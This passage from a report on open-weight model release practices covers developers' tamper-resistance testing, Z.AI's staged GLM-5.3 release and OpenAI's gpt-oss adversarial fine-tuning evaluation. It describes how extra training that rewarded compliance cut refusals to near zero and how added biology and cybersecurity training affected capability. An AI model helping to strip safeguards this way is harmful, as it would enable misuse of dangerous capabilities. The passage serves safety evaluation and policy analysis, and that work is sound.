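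Under these rules, a barrier of a few hundred dollars would rarely change a decision, since a well-resourced attacker could easily pay that much. But the rules are voluntary. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) observes that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

### What developers test before release

Few developers report testing their models in this way. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded families of open-weight language models released between January and October 2025, one from each organisation. Six developers mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind. None mentioned training for tamper resistance, and only OpenAI reported tests under tampering, for gpt-oss. The other nine, including Alibaba (Qwen3), DeepSeek (DeepSeek-R1) and Z.AI (GLM-4.5), may have run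 such tests without reporting them.

Practice may have changed since then. In 2026, Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners and then more widely. It released downloadable weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues present this as an example of careful release, though their account does not mention fine-tuning attacks.

For gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. A short extra stage of training that rewarded compliance cut the refusal rate on unsafe prompts to nearly zero while preserving general ability. Further training in biology, with web browsing, raised scores substantially, although the model still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Training in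 cybersecurity made little difference, mainly because the model failed by carrying out long tasks poorly, rather than by refusing or lacking knowledge.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed these results and concluded that the altered model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI also tested other open models to see whether releasing gpt-oss would advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, at least one of them already scored about as well as gpt-oss.

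The test had a gap that matters for filtered models. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data, but its attack relied mainly on reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. OpenAI acknowledged that further pretraining on the removed documents might have improved the model's abilities more.

OpenAI justified the release by pointing to the altered model's limited abilities. That argument works only while open models remain below the High threshold. OpenAI expects that even small open models may eventually reach High capability, and says that continuing to release them safely will probably require new approaches, such as ways to stop users from fine-tuning a model for particular tasks.
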